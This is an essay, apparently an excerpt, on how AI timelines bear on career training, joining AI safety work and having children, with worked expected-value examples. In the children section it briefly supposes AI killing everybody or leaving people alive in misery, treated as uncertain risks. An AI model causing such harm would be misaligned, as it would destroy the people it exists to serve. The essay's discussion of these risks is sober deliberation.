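Boaz Barak, a professor who also works on alignment at an AI company, gives young people more general reassurance in *You will be OK*. If a disaster you can't influence has some chance X of happening, he writes, you should concentrate on the remaining 1 − X, where your choices matter. He points out that a generation of Americans and Russians grew up with a real chance of nuclear war and got on with their lives.

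Planning only for the cases without a disaster is good advice about worrying, but it can mislead someone considering a long training. She would accept a 17% pay rise for five years of study when, at a 10% hazard rate, she needs 72%. Even a disaster she can't prevent matters to her decision, because it can come after she has spent years training and before she has benefited much. She can safely ignore it only if all her options would be equally bad if it happened, counting the years before it.

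Uncertainty itself was another reason some of Barak's younger readers were not reassured. One replied that people in a bad economy can lower their expectations and make small improvements. But when experts disagree about whether AI will automate a few percent of jobs or nearly all of them, a person without money can't hedge against every possibility, and has to form her own view of a technical subject before she can choose a career. Another reader, whom students often ask for advice, tells them he doesn't know what they should do, though he wouldn't go into entry-level software.

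Barak accepted much of this. He still thinks that fast change can suit the young, and that people with ten or fifteen years' experience may suffer more, since they are less adaptable but not yet senior or financially secure. The payroll figures so far suggest that younger workers are suffering more.

### Working on the risk itself

For people trying to reduce the danger, a job's value depends on when their help arrives. Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, describes three scenarios in the full interview it published. The AI companies may be right that they will have an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, which could bring AGI by about 2028 to 2030. Bottlenecks may delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s. Or progress from present methods may run out, followed by a plateau that could last decades.

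Some people argue for acting as if AGI will come soonest, because the world would then be least prepared and each person's help would count for more. Todd sees a reason for young people to plan for a later date. A first-year student may not have graduated by 2029, whereas someone who has spent ten years working their way up in government may be able to do ten or a hundred times as much as a new graduate.

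Suppose a student can contribute 1 unit if she starts now, or 10 if she first spends eight years building skills and contacts. If AGI comes within those eight years, early help counts five times as much, but she will have given none if she was still preparing. With these invented figures, she should prepare unless she thinks the chance of AGI within eight years is above 64%. A senior official who can contribute 10 now and only 12 after eight more years should start at once if she thinks that chance is above about 4%. The example somewhat understates the value of starting early, because people also learn at work, but it shows why two people with the same timeline can reasonably choose differently. Todd thinks few people should act as if nothing beyond the next three years matters.

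People can help without being researchers. Todd's organisation asked employers it considers effective about what they lack, and many named operations, which includes management, hiring and accounting. He says people can move into such roles within a couple of months. He recommends a crash course on AI, then many conversations with people at organisations one might join, a sample piece of work and a lot of applications. The bookkeeper could therefore apply to keep the accounts of an AI safety group without first training for five years.

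How much good her move would do depends on who would otherwise have done the job. If another applicant would have done it 90% as well, she contributes only the other 10%, even if the job is very important. If the post would have stayed empty, her contribution is everything she does in it. Organisations that say they are short of staff may be short only of unusually good staff. But there are real bottlenecks. According to Qureshi, METR has about thirty promising projects and the staff for only one or two each quarter, so doing them all would take roughly four to seven years. A donor who pays for another researcher there may accomplish more than she would by changing jobs.

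The work also has to reduce the danger. Mowshowitz warns that people who go into AI to help usually end up making it more capable, which he thinks makes things worse. Suppose a job that makes AI more capable does as much harm as a safety job does good. Then the bookkeeper should move only if she is more than 50% sure she would end up in the safety job. Keeping the books for a small nonprofit carries less of this risk than joining an AI company in the hope of changing it from within.

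### Whether to have children

People who expect AI soon have argued for years about whether to have children. In the LessWrong discussion *Would you have a baby in 2024*, one participant argued that anyone who wanted a child anyway had almost nothing to lose by having one. If AI goes well, the child will have a wonderful life, and if it kills everybody quickly, it won't matter whether you had a child. Others objected that it would matter a great deal, because parents would live with the fear of losing the child as well as their own lives, and the child might not want to die.

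A better argument is that a childhood is worth having for its own sake. On the same forum, someone close to starting a family asked whether a child's happiness would be false if it depended on a future that might never come. Several people replied that as children they had enjoyed games and books without thinking about the future. One parent had assumed that a baby would not be worth having if the world ended within a few years, but changed her mind a month after hers was born.

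Julia Wise (2024), in *Raising children on the eve of AI*, agrees. She thinks it is better to have a reasonably happy life that ends early than never to be born, and that another five, ten or twenty years would still be very worthwhile for her children. Her older ones told her that they are glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. Their answer is weak evidence, because children could hardly tell their mother anything else and the unborn can't be asked. But few people who had a happy childhood would disagree with them.

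Wise says she is assuming the worst outcome is death. Someone who thinks AI might leave people alive in misery has a much stronger reason not to have children. Wise hasn't worked through that possibility, and advises undecided people to think about it more than she has.

Defenders of having children also point out that about half of all the children ever born died before they were fifteen, and their parents had them anyway. Critics reply that those parents could expect some of their children to grow up. If each of four children independently has an even chance of surviving, the chance of losing all of them is one in sixteen, whereas with an even chance of human extinction it is one in two. This objection is sound, but it concerns the parents' grief more than the child's life, since a child who dies at ten has lived equally long in both cases.

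Parents may also consider their own happiness. One participant in the LessWrong discussion noted that if the first years are a chore and the rewards come later, having a child could make a parent less happy overall if timelines are short. Suppose that each of the first two years lowers a parent's total happiness by 3 points and each of the next thirty-eight raises it by 1. She can expect a net gain unless the chance of a fatal catastrophe is above about 13% a year, or roughly even odds within five years. The argument therefore holds only if timelines are very short, and it doesn't apply to parents who enjoy the baby from the start.

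Whether to have children is a harder question for people whose work might reduce the danger, because raising a child takes time they could spend on that work. One AI forecaster has decided against a second child since he began to expect advanced AI sooner. Mowshowitz says it still makes sense to have children, and would consider a different answer only for the very few people who are uniquely placed to help. Wise accepts that people may make such personal decisions however they like, and that the work may matter more to some of them. But she thinks it would harm a field if people took childlessness as a sign of dedication.

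Wise has made only small changes to how she raises her children. They still go to school, partly because the pandemic convinced her that they wouldn't be happier at home. She compares preparing them for ordinary careers to training a blacksmith in 1750, when factories were coming but would take a while to arrive. She tries to live a little more as if life might be short, with more hugs and more travel, even when a trip means missing school. She says little to them about AI. Mowshowitz wouldn't hide the danger from his children either, but sees no use in stressing to children that they may not grow up.

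The bookkeeper should also consider that she could lose her job to AI, a risk few people in these debates mention. If she has a baby and then loses her income, she will have to support two people on her savings, so having a child gives her more reason to build up savings she can reach quickly.

### When waiting is also a decision

When people are unsure about a decision they can't undo, it often helps to wait and learn more. Waiting works fairly well for training. If the bookkeeper waits a year before starting a course, she loses about one of the thirty years at a higher salary, but by then she may know much more about what AI can do. Having a child is harder to undo than training, but waiting is also riskier, because she is thirty-five and won't be able to have one if she waits too long. Someone in the LessWrong discussion asked what to do if waiting several years isn't an option, and nobody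 there had a good answer.

Suppose a woman has a 90% chance of having a child if she tries now and a 75% chance if she waits five years. She values having a child at 10 points if there is no catastrophe while the child is growing up, and at −5 if there is. She thinks the probability of such a catastrophe is 20%. Trying now is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5) = 6.3 points. Suppose also that in five years she will know for certain whether the catastrophe is coming, and will have a child only if it isn't. Waiting is then worth 0.75 × 0.8 × 10 = 6 points, so she should try now, even though she would be certain if she waited. Waiting becomes the better choice only if she thinks the probability of catastrophe is above 25%, and the true threshold is higher because she won't actually be certain in five years.

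On these figures, a younger woman whose chances would stay at 90% should wait, because waiting would be worth 7.2 points. Freezing her eggs might preserve some of that choice for an older woman, though not reliably. If the bookkeeper comes to agree with Wise that even a short childhood is worth having, the −5 becomes positive. She would then want a child whatever she learned about AI, and waiting would only lower her chance of having one.
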